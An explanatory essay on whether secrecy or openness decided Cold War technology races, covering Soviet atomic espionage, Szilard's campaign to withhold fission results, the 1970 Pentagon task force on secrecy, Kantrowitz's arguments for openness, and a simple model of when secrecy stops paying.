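# Did secrecy or openness decide the technology races of the Cold War?

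## The question and the background it needs

During the Cold War, which ran from the late 1940s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States and its allies raced the Soviet Union and its allies to build better nuclear weapons, ciphers, computers, aircraft and spacecraft. Some of this work was secret and limited to people with security clearances, and some took place in universities and companies that published papers and sold their products widely. Within months of the first atomic bomb, scientists and officials were arguing over whether secrecy helped. The argument has returned with artificial intelligence, as companies and governments decide how much of their models and research to keep to themselves.

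Two cases from the period seem to favour openness. The United States guarded its nuclear secrets more closely than almost anything else. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) recounts that in 1946 Congress cut off even Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. The Soviet Union nevertheless exploded a copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949. American computing was far more open, yet the Soviet Union never caught up in that field. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at three years or more in memory chips and more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage, and forecast that it would grow. Soviet-bloc engineers had plenty of information to work with. Another CIA report judged that IBM's technical information, some of it openly available, had helped them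 more than the IBM machines they acquired and studied.

### Why the contrast proves nothing by itself

Nuclear weapons and computers differed in many ways besides secrecy, including how many a country needed. One successful explosion made the Soviet Union a nuclear power. Yuli Khariton, the physicist who directed the design of its bomb, told Higgins, in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, that plutonium was so scarce that the Soviet Union probably had no bomb between its first test in 1949 and its second in 1951. A country needed computers in large numbers. In the 1970s Time's *Soviet Union* counted 300,000 computers in the United States against an estimated 22,000 in the Soviet Union, and three quarters of the American machines did commercial work such as billing and payroll. The Soviet Union had no comparable market to pay for the next generation of machines.

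Chipmakers also learn by producing in volume. Companies outside the Communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller. American manufacturers credited much of their progress to these huge production runs, from which they could quickly learn what steps were spoiling the chips.

The Soviet bomb project and Soviet computing also differed in money and talent. In January 1946 Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the bomb project's scientific head, to build on "a Russian scale" and not to worry about cost, according to Kurchatov's *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov* and Stalin (1946). That June the government ordered a secret design bureau for the bomb to be built without an approved estimate, paying whatever the work turned out to cost. The order, the Wilson Center's *Soviet Council of Ministers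 Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), also raised salaries at the site by 75 to 100 percent. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, rank the physicists who went there among the most sophisticated in Europe. Soviet computing as a whole had nothing like this priority, though it did better in the areas that had it. The CIA thought in 1985 that the country had enough computers for its most urgent low-volume projects, military and civilian.

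People tend to judge the nuclear and computing races by different standards. The Soviet Union partly kept up in computing if keeping up means having a few working units for the state's most pressing needs. But it had not caught up in nuclear weapons in 1949 if the standard is reliable units in quantity.

The technologies also became outdated at different rates. An atomic bomb built to a 1945 design was still a powerful weapon in 1949, but Soviet copies of American microprocessors mostly came out four to seven years after the originals, by which time the American firms were selling better ones.

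The Soviet Union was secretive too. The CIA attributed the Soviet lag in computers partly to "extraordinary compartmentalization", which meant giving each group only the information its own task required. Soviet teams repeated one another's work because they did not know about it. In computing, then, a fairly open country was ahead of a very secretive one. Both countries were secretive about nuclear weapons, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of secrecy on that race.

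### Three questions in place of one

"Did secrecy work?" runs together three things that need separate evidence.

The question has three parts. The first is the denial effect, which is the extra time a rival needs because someone kept information from it. The second is how much progress a country or firm loses because its own people cannot share, check or build on secret work. The third is whether either effect decided who led. A lead here means how much earlier one side has a working technology than the other.

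Suppose a country would lead by *L* years if it published everything. Secrecy adds *D* years by delaying the rival and subtracts *C* years by slowing the country's own work, so the lead becomes *L* + *D* − *C*. Secrecy lengthens the lead only if *D* is larger than *C*, and it changes who comes first only if *L* and *L* + *D* − *C* have opposite signs. A country with a long lead can therefore stay ahead despite many leaks, and a country that is well behind will not get ahead by classifying its work.

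Khariton told Higgins that stolen American plans brought the Soviet test forward by two or three years. If he was right, perfect American secrecy would have delayed the test until 1951 or 1952 and extended the American lead from four years to six or seven. The United States would have been first either way. The estimate does not show whether two or three more years of monopoly would have mattered, which depends on diplomacy and war plans. It also leaves out *C*, which Khariton was in no position to know about.

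The effects on a technology's owner and on its rival often move together, which makes them hard to measure. After the Second World War, the American government released much of the wartime radar research done at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Wallerstein (1982), in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, describes the benefit as enormous for universities and industry at home and abroad, including in the Soviet Union. Because the same publications helped both the United States and its rival, an account that considers only one of these effects will tend to confirm what its author expected.

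### Who led, and when

The table gives the main dates in the four fields. The hydrogen bomb dates, except for the 1955 test, come from Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996). The early ranking in computing comes from Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*.

| Field | Dates | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: atomic bomb | United States, July 1945; Soviet Union, August 1949 | United States, by four years |
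| Nuclear weapons: hydrogen bomb | First tests: United States, November 1952; Soviet Union, August 1953, with a different design. The Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb, the type that became standard, in November 1955 | United States, by about three years for the two-stage bomb |
| Cryptography: public-key methods | British government cryptographers, in secret, 1970–1974; American academics, in the open, 1976–1977 | The secret side, by a few years |
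| Computing | Working electronic computers in several countries, including the Soviet Union, by the early 1950s; American lead of 3 to more than 10 years in 1985 | United States throughout, with Britain second at the start |
| Aerospace: spaceflight | First satellite: Soviet Union, October 1957; United States, January 1958. First person in orbit: Soviet Union, April 1961; United States, February 1962. First people on the Moon: United States, July 1969 | Soviet Union at first; United States by the end of the 1960s |

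The cryptography row differs from the others because it covers a race between secret agencies and open researchers in friendly countries. They were looking for public-key methods, which let two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The relative progress of American and Soviet codebreakers is much harder to date because so much of their work is still secret.

These dates mark when something first worked, so they understate how far behind the second country was. In computing, the CIA estimated that counting volume and quality would add at least several years to the American lead. Another CIA report found that Soviet scientists built electronic computers almost as early as Western scientists did, but Soviet industry then fell behind.

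### The rules and the institutions

Classification is a government's legal restriction of information to people cleared to see it. In the American system, officials give information a designation such as "Secret" and then limit access through physical security and a test of who needs to know, according to Quist's handbook *Security Classification of Information*. Before 1940 the United States put almost no limits on scientific information outside a small amount held by the armed services, according to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter of the same handbook. In 1940 a few physicists began to hold back their results on nuclear fission for fear of helping Germany. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, replaced this voluntary secrecy with strict rules under its military head, General Leslie Groves.

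Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which handed the programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created Restricted Data, a legal category for information on nuclear weapons. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, so lawyers call it "born secret". Under this rule, the government went to court in 1979 to stop the journalist Howard Morland and his magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing the main features of the hydrogen bomb. Morland had no clearance and had seen no secret documents; he had worked out the features from interviews and encyclopedia articles. The government eventually dropped the case, as Wilson (2021) describes in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*.

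Other secrets fell under presidential orders, which successive presidents rewrote. A 1951 law allowed the Patent Office to block a patent on an invention with military uses and forbid the inventor to talk about it. The main Western cryptography agencies were the National Security Agency in the United States and the Government Communications Headquarters in Britain. Both worked almost entirely in secret.

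Export controls are legal limits on selling or sending goods, software or technical information abroad. From 1949 to 1994, Western states coordinated theirs through a committee called CoCom.

The Soviet Union kept its bomb designers at Design Bureau No. 11, in a town east of Moscow that it removed from maps. The state was secretive even toward the designers, and Khariton and his colleagues suspected that it had hidden a second team from them, ready to take over if they failed.

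### Five kinds of secret

How long a secret can last depends heavily on what it is about. *Subjective and Objective Secrets*, another chapter of Quist's handbook, describes how Groves and the physicist Louis Ridenour each sorted secrets into three classes in 1945. Sorting them into five kinds is more useful for comparing the Cold War races.

The shortest-lived secret is that a technology is possible at all, because a state can keep it only until it uses or demonstrates the technology. American physicists were unsure for years whether an atomic bomb was possible. President Roosevelt approved a serious effort only after three National Academy of Sciences committees had studied the matter, and scientists at Los Alamos were still uncertain in 1945 that their method of setting off plutonium would work. The explosions that summer showed everyone that a bomb was possible. They also ended a dispute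 among Soviet physicists, who had been reluctant to drop their own design for an American one that nobody had tested.

A scientific principle is a fact of nature, such as the critical mass of uranium-235, the amount that will sustain an explosive chain reaction. Ridenour explained to a Senate committee in 1946 why such facts are hard to keep secret. His listeners could not learn a number he had merely thought of, but they could measure the critical mass of uranium even if he refused to tell them. Reaching a result without information from whoever reached it first is called independent discovery. Secrecy about a principle therefore delays a competent rival with the right materials only for as long as the measurement takes.

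Designs are less fixed than facts of nature, because several different devices can exploit the same fact. A rival may find another design that works as well, and a stolen design may be a bad one. The early American hydrogen bomb plans that reached Moscow, for example, were unworkable. A rival can also learn a design through reverse engineering, which means taking a finished product apart to work out how to build it.

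Production know-how is the skill of actually making the thing. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and by working with others, and which documents do not fully convey. Mackenzie and Spinardi compare it to riding a bicycle, which few people could teach through written instructions. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, gives an example from Iran, whose engineers had the information and materials to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. Many of the centrifuges flew apart because technicians had assembled them with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor spinning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more. A spy would have been unlikely to look for an instruction to wear gloves.

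Even full access to documents does not make up for missing skills. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, yet their first two tests failed. Dennis attributes the failures partly to a lack of skill, though the staff were also trying novel designs. Engineers copying a design in another country also have to work with different materials. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023), pointed out that Soviet epoxies, washers and solder differed from American ones, so engineers had to establish their properties afresh even when they had full American details.

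Groves thought this was the biggest secret of all. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, he told Congress in 1945 that no other nation had the skill of American workers and managers or would acquire it "in a hurry", and he predicted that a Soviet bomb would take 20 years. It took four years. Dennis seems closer to the record in judging that a lack of tacit knowledge rarely stops a weapons programme, but makes early failures more likely and the whole effort slower and more expensive.

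The last kind covers operational plans and weaknesses. The date of an invasion fits in one sentence, and anyone who steals it will understand it. A rival cannot discover it through research, because it is somebody's decision. It needs protection only until the day arrives, and its owner can change it if it leaks. A weakness, such as a flaw that lets outsiders read a cipher, is like a scientific principle in that others can find it unaided. But it loses its value to the finder once the victim learns of it and fixes it. During the Second World War, the Allies read much of the traffic that Germany sent on its Enigma cipher machines, and they went to great lengths to hide this because a change in German procedure could have shut them out.

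## Arguments from principle for openness and for secrecy

Scientists who had worked on secret weapons argued throughout the Cold War about which kinds of secret a country should try to keep, and for how long. One of the strongest official attacks on broad secrecy came from the Pentagon's own advisers. In 1969 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts, set up a Task Force on Secrecy under the physicist Frederick Seitz. Its members included Edward Teller, the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb. The task force's report (Defense Science Board, 1970) called for "major surgery" on the Pentagon's classification system.

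### The 1970 task force

The Pentagon had asked how long classified information was likely to stay unknown to potential enemies. The task force replied that "one may guess" at about five years, on average, for tightly controlled information, and that nobody should rely on vital information staying secret for more than a year. Elsewhere in the report, the task force was more pessimistic, writing that classified information in general was unlikely to stay secret for five years and might well reach others within one, through spies, independent discovery or other means.

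These figures were judgments, and the report gives no sample of secrets or count of leaks to support them. The one-year figure also resembles what Teller already believed. The Harvard Crimson's *Teller Asks Release Of Secrets by U.S* reports that he told a student audience in 1963 that the Russians probably knew all of America's secrets, including those it would discover in the next few years. In Reason's *The Secrecy Charade* (1982), he called it his "firm belief" that keeping secrets from the Soviet Union for more than a year was useless. The task force's estimate and Teller's should probably count as one opinion.

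Other insiders disagreed. Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the Second World War, said in 1948 that the idea that no secret lasts long "flies in the face of the facts". Quist reports that his example was a method of detecting submarines with pulses, which the United States had spent years developing and kept secret to great advantage in the war. John Foster, who held the Pentagon post that commissioned the 1970 report, told senators in 1974 that there was "no magic formula" for how long to keep something classified.

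*Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an appendix to Quist's handbook, estimates the chance that someone will betray a secret. It assumes that about one cleared person in 100,000 is a spy, so the chance of betrayal grows in proportion to the number of people who know the secret. For a project with 1,000 people, the chance is one in a hundred. But according to the appendix, its constants may be wrong by a factor of ten, so the chance could be anywhere between one in a thousand and one in ten. The assumed rate is also based on publicly reported spies, and the most successful ones may never have been reported.

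The task force proposed to cut the volume of classified scientific and technical information by perhaps as much as 90 percent, partly because officials with fewer secrets could guard them better. It wanted every classified document to carry an expiry date, normally one to five years away. Under the existing rules, much Top Secret technical material took twelve years to become public. If a secret reached Moscow after one year, the remaining eleven years of classification would keep it only from Americans and their friends.

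The task force wanted to leave research and early development open and to concentrate protection near the "blueprint" stage, on detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. It thought a capable group could easily rediscover certain kinds of technical information once it decided to try, and cited the British and Chinese hydrogen bombs. It also believed that openness had helped American work on transistors, electronics and reactors. This advice fits the difference between principles and production know-how, but a rival who steals drawings and manufacturing instructions still lacks much of the tacit knowledge needed to use them, so classifying them may add less delay than the task force supposed. The task force conceded that restrictions on production information might hold back American industry at least as much as countries willing to spy.

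The task force thought that the United States might gain more than it lost by abolishing secrecy altogether, even if no other country followed. It did not recommend this, mainly because officials and the public were too attached to secrecy in defence work and the laws would be hard to change. It also listed areas where it expected classification to continue, including diplomatic negotiations, war plans, intelligence sources and unfixed weaknesses in weapons. Some of these exceptions would make sense whatever the public thought. Teller, who was as hostile to secrecy as anyone on the task force, accepted that publishing the routes of nuclear submarines would defeat the purpose of having them.

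### Bohr's open world

According to a member of the task force, Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had joined the wartime bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark, said that secrecy works well for a closed society but that openness is one of an open society's strongest weapons. A sharper version of the remark later became famous, but it does not appear in Bohr's main public statement on the subject, where he makes a quite different argument.

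In his *Open Letter to the United Nations*, Bohr (1950) argued for openness as a way to prevent an arms race. He had told President Roosevelt in 1944 that any advantage from the bomb would be temporary, and in 1945 he said that any large industrial nation might soon be able to build one. If nations prepared in secret, each would have to fear what the others were doing. The only safeguard he could see was for all of them to share their scientific information and open their major industrial and military projects to international control. No government would agree to this without a guarantee of its own security, so he wanted the country that was ahead to make the offer early, before it looked like a threat.

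Neither Churchill nor Roosevelt took this up. In *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, Aaserud describes Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May 1944 as a disaster. Roosevelt seemed much friendlier in August, but he and Churchill then agreed to have someone look into Bohr's activities and make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

Bohr's plan needed Soviet agreement, and he recognised that opening up would demand more of countries that had been developing in seclusion, which was a good reason to expect a refusal. He argued in 1948 that the offer would be worth making anyway, because a government that refused would be confessing a lack of confidence in its own cause. A refusal might have won the United States some sympathy abroad, but it would not have revealed what Soviet laboratories were doing. After American and Soviet scientists exchanged information at a 1955 conference on atomic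 energy, Seitz and the physicist Eugene Wigner warned, as quoted by Quist, that it would be "very hard to stay ahead in the game" if the other side learned everything the Americans knew and the Americans learned nothing in return.

### Kantrowitz's case and the replies to it

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist whose experiments had helped missile warheads survive re-entry into the atmosphere, thought that openness would benefit a country even if the other side stayed closed. In *The Weapon of Openness* (Kantrowitz, 1989), he accepted that publishing helps a rival but claimed that, in a long peacetime rivalry, it helps an open society more. He also admitted that researchers like him are biased towards openness because they build their careers on publication.

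He first argued that a secret project suffers because outsiders cannot criticise it. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he described science as trying out ideas and eliminating the errors. People inside a hierarchy seldom consider a new idea until somebody outside has taken it up, and secrecy makes that much harder. He thought this mattered most for large advances, because a small improvement needs little new knowledge and a good plan may be enough.

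Private companies are a counterexample, since they routinely develop products in secret and many innovate very well. Kantrowitz had a partial answer, because he was suspicious of work that neither the public nor the market could check, and a company with a bad product soon hears about it from its customers. A secret weapon, however, may go decades without being used against an enemy. So a weaker form of the argument holds. A secret project needs some outside test of its work, but publication is only one way to get it.

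Kantrowitz next argued that secret projects settle technical disputes by politics. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people have reasons to protect. In open science, a critic can attack a cherished error in a journal or at a meeting, but in a secret project the side with more influence usually wins.

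But open disputes can become political too. Even when critics have the information they need, somebody still has to judge between them. Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, a profile of Kantrowitz, recounts a congressional hearing on the safety of nuclear power, with eight Nobel laureates backing each side. Kantrowitz had spent years promoting a "science court", where opposing experts would cross-examine each other in public, because ordinary public debate was so bad at establishing facts.

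Kantrowitz also argued that secrecy hides waste and wrongdoing. President Reagan's 1982 order on classification forbade officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or embarrassing mistakes. Kantrowitz remarked that this amounted to ordering the inefficient not to conceal their inefficiency. *A Proposal to Reduce Government* (2015) explains that officials have incentives to keep secrets, since they may face criticism for failing to protect a secret but rarely for classifying too much, and secrecy lets them carry out controversial policies with little debate.

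The waste that secrecy causes is hard to measure, partly because outsiders cannot see it and partly because newspapers report more of the failures of open projects. Governments can also find mistakes without making a project public, by sending in reviewers with security clearances. The 1970 task force examined one project under "special access" rules, which limit a secret to an especially small group, and concluded that officials should never have applied those rules to it. But it examined only one such project, and a review every few years is a poor substitute for constant criticism.

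His last premise was that secrecy works well in a short emergency but badly in a long rivalry. People who join a new organisation in wartime bring the habits of open science and will not tolerate colleagues who abuse secrecy to get ahead. Over the years, some people do abuse it, others see that this works, and the abuse spreads. This would explain how the Manhattan Project could be both secret and successful. The task force had offered a simpler explanation in 1970, which was that most of the best scientists were inside the secret projects during the war, so those projects had plenty of good critics.

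Kantrowitz claimed that secret organisations get steadily worse, but some, such as the National Security Agency, worked in secret for decades without any obvious decline. This is weak evidence against him, because a secret agency can hide its decline and larger budgets can make up for it. Still, the burden of proof was his, and he offered little evidence. One member of the task force had predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre if trends continued for another ten years. That prediction is hard to check without a security clearance.

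Kantrowitz's broadest evidence was that technology had advanced fastest in the most open societies since the Industrial Revolution. Those societies also differed from others in their wealth, markets and laws, so the pattern is weak evidence about the effects of secrecy. He told Reason magazine that he still needed to study the history of secrecy to make his case properly.

### Choosing what to disclose

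A government can take a middle course between publishing everything and hiding everything. It can release information that helps its own side more than its rivals, and it can share some information only with people it trusts. The American physicists who withheld their fission results from publication in 1940 still circulated them to other American researchers in the field. Quist thinks this policy probably helped national security.

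Kantrowitz's practical proposal was also selective. His main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles, which an enemy might defeat with decoys that looked like warheads. Kantrowitz wanted to keep the designs of American decoys secret and to pay universities for separate, open research on the science of telling decoys from warheads. In Reason, Teller likewise wanted no secrecy about laws of nature but thought that know-how could be protected, as industry had long done. Although both men described openness as a weapon, their positions were close to the task force's.

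In his 1999 talk *Balancing National Security Concerns with Scientific Openness*, May argued that such a policy might suit the United States in particular, because the country that invests most in research is usually best placed to use whatever becomes common knowledge. He pointed out that American defence research had been the most open in the world and that other countries had fallen further behind it. He acknowledged that American spending was a principal cause, so this record does not establish how much openness contributed. The task force had already consulted May in 1970, when he directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore.

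Selective disclosure depends on choosing the right information to keep secret. May wanted a clear boundary around a small body of secrets, and complained that officials were blurring it by restricting material that had long been in textbooks. Sharing secrets more widely, even among trusted people, also raises the risk of a leak.

### When secrecy stops paying

A simple model helps to show what these disagreements turn on. Its numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that secrecy sets a rival back once, by *d* years, and slows its owner's progress by a fraction *s* for as long as it lasts. The rival does its own research and otherwise advances at its usual speed. After *T* years, secrecy has changed the owner's lead by

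*d* − *sT*.

The change falls to zero when *T* = *d*/*s*. If secrecy delays the rival by two years and slows the owner by 20 percent, its advantage is gone after 2/0.2 = 10 years. After that, the owner would have had a longer lead by publishing from the start.

The Tolman Committee, which advised the Manhattan Project on what to declassify, reasoned in much the same way in 1945. It thought there were probably good reasons to control much scientific information closely if war was likely within five or ten years. But in the longer run, perhaps twenty years later, it thought the same policy would weaken the country "disastrously", as Quist quotes it. The committee put no figures on the delay or the slowdown.

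The break-even date is very sensitive to both the slowdown and the delay. If secrecy slows the owner by only 5 percent, a two-year delay gives a net advantage for 40 years. If the slowdown is 20 percent and the delay is only one year, the advantage is gone after five. An even more pessimistic 1946 report on wartime science, also quoted by Quist, concluded that secrecy had reduced the American advantage even during the war, because enemy scientists had so often found the same techniques independently.

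Kantrowitz's claim that secret organisations decay matters less than it first seems, because even a constant slowdown eventually uses up the benefit of a one-time delay to a rival. Decay only changes when that happens. If the slowdown began at zero and grew by two percentage points a year, for example, a two-year delay would last about 14 years. A defence of permanent secrecy must therefore show that secrecy keeps slowing the rival each year by at least as much as it slows the owner, not only that secret agencies stay as good as they were.

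The result changes again if the rival can only copy, because it cannot get ahead of what the owner has built. Anything that slows the owner then slows the rival too. The table assumes that the owner would lead by three years if it published everything, with the same two-year delay and 20 percent slowdown as before.

| Years of secrecy | Lead over a rival doing its own research | Lead over a rival that can only copy |
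|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 years | 5 years |
| 10 | 3 years | 5 years |
| 20 | 1 year | 5 years |

The independent rival draws level after 25 years, but the copier stays five years behind for as long as the secrecy lasts. Secrecy also slows both the owner and the copier. After 20 years the owner has made only 16 years' worth of progress, and the copier has made 12 years' worth instead of the 17 it would have made under openness. The owner would have stayed ahead of the copier even if it had published everything.

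The Soviet Union had first-rate nuclear physicists who could do without American designs, but its microprocessor industry mostly copied American chips. On the model's assumptions, prolonged American secrecy was much more likely to backfire against the physicists than against the chipmakers. A country that copies can also start doing its own research, particularly if the country it copies has slowed down enough to make that worthwhile.

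## What intelligence archives show about the Soviet atomic bomb

The thefts that preceded the first Soviet atomic bomb are among the best documented thefts of military secrets. Since the 1990s the Russian government has released many records of the project, including stolen papers and its scientific head's comments on them. At the end of the Second World War, American investigators also saved 394 German reports on nuclear research. Historians can therefore check what two rivals of the United States knew, when they learned it and what they did with it.

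### Szilard's campaign for silence

Physicists made the first attempt to keep nuclear research from a rival, in this case Germany. In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, heard that German chemists had split the uranium atom. He feared a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others, and he wanted his colleagues to stop publishing. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" but later agreed to abide by a majority vote. Under Szilard's plan, authors would still submit papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

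Several American and British physicists agreed to Szilard's scheme, but it failed because it needed every leading laboratory to join and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and they needed credit for their discoveries to raise money. A mistaken press release had also led them to think that Americans had already published the main result. In April 1939 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom released. Scientists in Britain and Germany then warned their governments about uranium, and both governments began to support research on it.

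Szilard had more success in 1940, after war had broken out in Europe. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and graphite, a form of carbon, was a convenient candidate. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the measurement, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it unpublished. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that predicted the element later called plutonium. That summer a committee of physicists began to screen American papers on fission before journals printed them.

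Weart thinks the carbon measurement may have been a valuable secret. German physicists made their own measurement, concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, a rare form of water they never had enough of. If Fermi had published his, Weart suggests, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed".

### Did the missing measurement mislead Germany?

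Later work on the German project gives little support to this idea. Walker, in *Nazis and the Bomb*, calls it a myth that Germany rejected graphite because of a measurement error by the physicist Walther Bothe. In Walker's account, Germany chose heavy water because a plant in occupied Norway seemed able to supply it fairly cheaply.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates Bothe's result from the German reports using modern data. His figure for neutron absorption in his graphite was about 20 percent too high, mainly because he relied on an inaccurate pre-war number that Fermi also used. The graphite was still unsuitable. By the corrected figures, it had roughly two to five times as much neutron-absorbing impurity as the American graphites that Fermi's group tested.

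Bothe would have learned from Fermi's measurement that the problem was impurities, not carbon itself. But Werner Heisenberg, the project's best-known theorist, had already predicted the same value in 1939, and Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen found boron in Bothe's type of graphite a few months after the experiment. When the German Army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurity and judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Germany's best graphite had depended on American petroleum coke, and those imports stopped in January 1940, before Fermi made his measurement.

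The Americans, who had the measurement, nearly gave up on graphite too. They succeeded after finding unusually pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company and giving graphite production the highest wartime priority.

So the secret probably did little to hold Germany back. If it had been published, German physicists might have looked for better graphite a year earlier. A Siemens manager claimed in 1947 that his company could have supplied a small quantity in 1940, but a reactor needed hundreds of tons. The Army also decided in early 1942 to keep the work at laboratory scale, because nobody could promise a weapon soon. Walker argues that Germany had no bomb because the country's leaders "did not really try".

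Holding back Turner's paper did not keep the idea of plutonium from Germany either. In the summer of 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a colleague of Heisenberg's, worked out from foreign publications that a reactor should produce a new element that could be used as an explosive. Physicists at Berkeley had published the first step towards making the element that June, without seeing the connection to bombs.

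The West's silence about fission may even have helped the Soviet Union. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography of the physicist Georgy Flerov, says that in 1942 he noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on one. His letter probably mattered less than it might have, because Soviet intelligence already had much better evidence than a gap in the journals.

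### From London and Los Alamos to Moscow

Soviet physicists had started on the problem themselves, using open publications. Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton published several papers on chain reactions in 1939 and 1940. In 1941 they estimated how much uranium a bomb would need, drawing on a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, had published in a Cambridge journal. Peierls had wondered whether he should publish it. He and his colleague Otto Frisch also used it for the secret memorandum that persuaded British officials to take the bomb seriously, as the historian David Holloway explains in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018).

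Soviet scientists also saw the military use of uranium. In February 1941, the *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* cited recent research, most of it published abroad, as evidence that a chain reaction was possible in uranium. Nearly all Soviet work on uranium stopped after Germany invaded that June.

In July 1941 a committee of six British physicists, code-named MAUD, reported that a uranium bomb was feasible and might take two or three years to build. Britain shared the report with American scientists, and in October Roosevelt heard its conclusions and approved further work. The report reached Moscow the same month through John Cairncross, a Briton spying for the Soviet Union. Nobody there acted on it. German armies were advancing on the city, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that material this good might be a trap.

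The United States and the Soviet Union therefore had much the same report at about the same time. The United States tested a bomb less than four years later, and the Soviet Union took almost eight. A lack of the information in the MAUD report cannot explain the gap. American physicists were also further along with their experiments, and their country had not been invaded.

In September 1942, Stalin ordered a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb geographies*, intelligence reports persuaded the Kremlin that such a weapon might come soon and made it take an interest in its own nuclear physicists. The work began slowly. The order required scientists to build an apparatus for separating uranium by 1 January 1943, but a progress report from that February, the Wilson Center's *About Implementation of the Decree No. 2352 cc* (1943), records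 that they had only drafted its design.

Kurchatov, the project's future head, first saw the intelligence in late 1942. According to Holloway, Kurchatov judged that very good physicists had written the MAUD report and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. But his laboratory had only 100 people in 1944, including support staff (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, 2025). That September, in his *Letter* to Beria (1944), Kurchatov described the enormous effort abroad and called the situation at home "completely unsatisfactory".

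The most detailed information came from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, went there in 1944 with the British team. He described the American plutonium bomb and reported properties of plutonium that Soviet physicists could not measure because they had no samples.

Ted Hall, an American physicist who offered his services to the Soviet Union at 19, also supplied the design. Moscow could compare his information with Fuchs's and be more confident that the design was not an American trick. Hall used a different courier from Fuchs, which later helped him escape prosecution when decrypted Soviet cables, known as Venona, exposed them both.

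The bombing of Hiroshima, which the whole world could see, led the Soviet government to make the atomic bomb its highest priority, which information from either spy had not done. The government had held good intelligence about the bomb for almost four years, and by the summer of 1945 it knew that the Americans were about to test one. Yet in May Kurchatov and Beria had asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Stalin turned the project into a crash programme on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima.

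### Why the scientists did the work again

Beria never entirely trusted the stolen material. *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's review of Holloway's book of the same name, quotes a Soviet intelligence officer who recalled that Beria had suspected from the beginning that the enemy was using disinformation to try to lure the Soviet Union into an enormous and useless expense.

Beria did not trust his scientists much either. When they started their first reactor in December 1946, he asked how he could be sure it was working. At a plutonium plant, a physicist offered to prove that a piece of metal was plutonium by letting him feel that it was warm. Beria replied that somebody could have heated it. After the 1949 test, he asked a physicist who had watched an American explosion in 1946 whether the two had looked alike.

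The Soviet physicists checked the stolen results by repeating the work, though most of them did not know they were doing so. Kurchatov could not reveal where his information came from, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and let his colleagues pursue them, which earned him a reputation for remarkable intuition.

The Soviet Union kept the stolen information secret to protect its spies, which made the information less useful in some of the ways secrecy usually does. Most of the people who could have applied it never saw it, and they could not ask questions about a document whose existence was secret.

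Confirming an answer is usually quicker than finding one. Kurchatov wrote to Mikhail Pervukhin, an official who oversaw the work, that espionage had allowed his laboratory "to bypass many very labor-intensive phases" of the research. He had some reason to overstate its value, since he wanted more material from the intelligence services. But his colleagues almost certainly saved time, because he had seen the results and was choosing which experiments they did.

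### The guide that the United States published

Days after Hiroshima, the American government published a history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, known as the Smyth Report after its author, the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946 and soon appeared in Russian (Shapin, 2021, *Loose Talk*). Even physicists who had worked on the project learned from it what other sections had been doing.

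Officials defended releasing the report by saying that its contents were already common knowledge among specialists, would soon come out anyway, or were not essential to building a bomb. The report also defined what former employees could safely discuss. Groves allowed its publication because he thought the important secrets were technical details that it left out.

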